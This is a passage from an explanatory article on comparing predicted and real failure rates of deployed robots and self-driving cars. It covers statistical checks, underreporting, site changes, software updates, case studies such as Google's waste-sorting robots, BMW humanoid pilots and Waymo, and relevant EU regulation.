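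But the prediction came from tests and has its own error. If it was based on 10 failures in 1,000 test errands, the fair comparison is between 10 in 1,000 and 60 in 4,000. A difference at least that large would arise about 23% of the time even if the true rates were equal. If the prediction was based on 100 failures in 10,000 test errands, it would arise about 1% of the time.

Failures also cluster. A mislabelled shelf might cause four wrong deliveries before anyone notices. If all failures came in fours, the hospital would have had 15 incidents when it expected 10, and the chance of 15 or more is about 8%. One mislabelled shelf would affect a sample of 4,000 errands spread over a month less than it would affect a single day's errands.

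The next step is to check whether the day's conditions matched the prediction. Suppose the robots had failed on 0.5% of test errands with familiar packaging and 3% with new packaging. With 20% new packaging, that gives the predicted 1%. If 30% of the day's items had new packaging, the expected rate becomes

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25%

or 50 failures. Half of the excess is then a coverage gap. The other ten failures could be luck, since 60 or more would occur about 9% of the time when 50 are expected. They could also come from a recognition gap or a software change, and the hospital would need paired errands to find out. It should make the same breakdown when the totals agree, because two errors can cancel.

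### How a field record can flatter a robot

Suppose the log shows 60 failed errands and another 120 that staff rescued. Without help, between 1.5% and 4.5% of errands would have failed, depending on how many of the rescues were necessary. The hospital should therefore record success without help, success with help, and failure as separate outcomes.

Staff also miss failures or don't report them. To estimate how many, someone can watch recordings of 1,000 randomly chosen errands. If 20 of those errands ended in a wrong delivery and 15 of the 20 are in the log, then about three-quarters of failures get logged, and 60 logged failures would mean roughly 80 real ones. An estimate based on only 20 failures is rough, but it is better than assuming the log is complete.

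A company may also leave the worst part of an event out of its reports. In October 2023, a driverless car from the US company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

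Companies often begin at sites that suit the robot, or change the site to suit it. For a pilot with humanoid robots, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. Such changes are sensible, but results from a modified site don't show how the robots would do at an unmodified one. If the hospital starts with the ward that has the widest corridors, it should compare that ward's record with a prediction for the same ward.

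Combining records from several software versions can hide a rise or fall in the failure rate. If one version fails on 0.5% of 2,000 errands and its successor on 1.5% of the next 2,000, the combined rate matches a prediction of 1%, even though the robots now fail three times as often. Each errand's record should therefore include the software version.

### Robots trained by RL, in offices and at an espresso machine

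In an older project by Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots, a careful test matched behaviour in the field in one respect but not in another. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 robots that sorted rubbish at 30 waste stations in three office buildings. The robots earned a reward of 1 for moving a misplaced item to the right bin and 0 otherwise.

The researchers set up comparable scenes in their laboratory and at one station in each building. The robots succeeded 92.7% of the time in the laboratory and 93% in the offices. The researchers then let the robots sort whatever the office workers had thrown away, and weighed the items in the wrong bins before and after sorting.

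| Period | Visits to waste stations | Reduction in misplaced waste, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The 93 and the 39 measure different things, and one large box can outweigh many cans, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the gap between test and deployment. The robots did as well on staged scenes in the offices as in the laboratory, so the buildings were not the main difficulty. The real rubbish was harder than the staged scenes, with overflowing bins, tightly packed items and some objects too big for the gripper. More people were in the offices during the last period, and the waste was more varied.

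The figures come from the developers and are based on limited data, with only 15 visits in one period. The table covers 343 visits, but Herzog and colleagues report a total of 3,803. The system also changed during the project, so the record covers more than one policy.

In a newer example, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the US robotics company Physical Intelligence that improves through RL on its own work. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how long the robot will take to succeed. The developers use its predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold, then train the policy on all the actions with their marks. When the robot is working, they give the policy the "better" mark as an input so that it produces that kind of action.

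On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also reports that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Calculating a failure rate from the 13 hours requires knowing how many drinks the robot attempted, how many failed and how often someone helped. If each attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed in the company's espresso tests, the robot had time for 234. Even if all 234 succeeded and were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.3%.

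Amin and colleagues use successes per hour because it combines speed with reliability, but a less reliable robot can still score higher. A robot that makes 20 good drinks an hour and spills two scores higher than one that makes 15 and spills none, so a hospital would want counts of both successes and spills.

### What humanoid factory pilots leave out

Reports on factory pilots of humanoids have the same problems, whatever training method the developers used. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes robots in South Carolina that loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in over 1,250 hours. Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in over 99% of cycles, and no interventions in a shift. Figure does not say whether the robots met these targets, as Assembly Magazine also noted.

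Some arithmetic shows why the missing figures matter. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, so a robot that only just met the placement target could have got 300 of them wrong. The total running time averages about 150 seconds per cycle, well above 84 seconds, but it may include waiting for the production line, so a reader cannot tell whether the robots were too slow. BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls the deployment successful but gives no success or intervention rate either.

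The Chinese company Leju ran a robot trial at the wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng, in a factory that Kiến Thức places in Zhejiang. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, written by an industry analyst, reports that the robots handled over 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98%, which could mean almost 1,200 failures. The robots took 35 to 40 seconds per part, against about 15 for a skilled worker. At 40 seconds and 98% success, a robot completes about 88 parts an hour, while the worker can do about 240.

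The robots' running time is also unclear. City News Service gives about 1,000 hours for 15 robots. If that is the fleet's total, each robot averaged only 67 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it averaged only four parts an hour. The article doesn't report who counted the failures or how often people stepped in.

Robots often work more slowly than people. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). Understanding AI (2026) reports that a Physical Intelligence robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of a set of household tasks, and succeeded 52% of the time.

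A company can let outsiders check some of its claims. AgiBot live-streamed a six-day factory trial in which its robots inspected tablet computers (Zhang, 2026, *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*). Viewers could in principle count the failures and interventions that happened on camera, though AgiBot chose the site and the task.

### The longer record of self-driving cars

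Self-driving cars have a much more extensive field record because they cover many miles and US regulators have required crash reports since 2021. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own analysis, its cars had roughly 0.02 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with about 0.2 for human drivers in the same areas.

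Waymo did this analysis and chose the human benchmark, but outsiders can check much of it against the public crash reports. The comparison applies to the cities and roads where Waymo operates. Even 127 million miles is too few to learn much about deaths. The US rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect about 1.5 deaths over that distance, with a more than 20% chance of none.

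Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's tests before release had not prevented this behaviour. The school district, whose cameras were independent of Waymo, had counted 19 cases by late November, including several after Waymo changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall in the form of another software update.

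### When to test again

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change, such as a change in hardware, software, calibration, communications, the task, or the behaviour of people nearby.

After a policy update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on paired errands, including some that are new to both. It can then install the update on a few randomly chosen robots while the rest keep the old version. Because both groups work during the same week, a difference between them is less likely to come from conditions on the wards. This is a stronger test than comparing last month's failures with this month's, and it shows the results of the new policy's actions, which shadow mode cannot.

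New hardware can change the input a policy receives and how the robot carries out its commands. At BMW, Figure is replacing its second-generation robots with a third generation that has new hands and palm cameras. The task is also changing, from loading sheet metal to sorting parts into a trolley, so the first pilot's record is weak evidence of how the second will go. If the new robots fail more often, BMW won't be able to tell from the failure totals alone whether the hardware or the task is responsible.

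At a new site, the evaluator has to test the robot on that site's ordinary work. Google's robots did equally well on staged scenes in both places, so repeating those scenes in another building would probably have revealed little. New objects at an old site can matter as much as a new site. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse that needed training for every new product, and each round of training produces an untested policy.

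Continued learning on the job makes this routine. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, says that RL from deployment has recently become practical at scale. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Physical Intelligence's method to a humanoid for shops. In both the original method and the adaptation, each round of training restarts from an earlier pre-trained model instead of adjusting the latest policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift. But restarting also means that a new policy may lose a skill the previous one had, so the hospital should not assume that an update only removes faults.

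Field monitoring can catch some of these losses quickly. The fleet does 28,000 errands a week, so a failure rate of 1% means about 280 failures. A rise of about 50 from one week to the next is larger than chance would usually produce. But a type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 errands happens only 2.8 times a week on average. Even if an update doubled that rate, one week's record would rarely show the increase clearly. If the developer updates the policy weekly, the hospital never gathers enough errands on any version to measure such failures, and has to test for them separately or ask for less frequent updates.

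### Who can require a check

In the EU, Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) already lets national market-surveillance authorities carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products, and access embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, which prevents a manufacturer from preparing a special robot for them. However, their power to enter premises covers businesses that make, import or supply the product, so an inspector would normally need a hospital's cooperation to watch robots on a ward.

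The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Someone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. An ordinary policy update may deserve a new test even if it does not meet this definition.

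The AI Act (2024/1689) will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, once its rules for those systems apply. Whether a robot counts as high-risk depends on its function and on the product law that covers it. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but changes through continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exception makes the hospital's own monitoring more important.

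For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field and report critical ones to the approval authority. None of these rules gives a hospital the right to run the blind, unannounced trials described earlier. The hospital should secure that right in the purchase contract, along with access to the logs and notice of every software change.

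### What a report should disclose

Ando proposes a short "deployment-evidence card" for robotics papers. It covers the robot and site, the length of the evaluation, the number of trials, human interventions, setup effort, response times, safety monitors, the update status, and the conditions in which the robot should not work. Authors can enter "not measured", which is more useful than silence because it stops readers from assuming a good result. To compare a prediction with a field record, a reader also needs to know:

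- the predicted rate, the date of the prediction, and the number of tests behind it;
- the definitions of success, failure and intervention, and whether they were the same in testing and at work;
- the exposure for each software version, site and type of hardware;
- how the company chose the sites, and what it changed there beforehand;
- the number of failures and rescued errands, with time per task and a human comparison;
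- who counted the events, who paid them, and how they checked for missing reports;
- which tests were unannounced, and what signs of a test remained;
- what changed after the record ended, and whether anyone has tested the new version.
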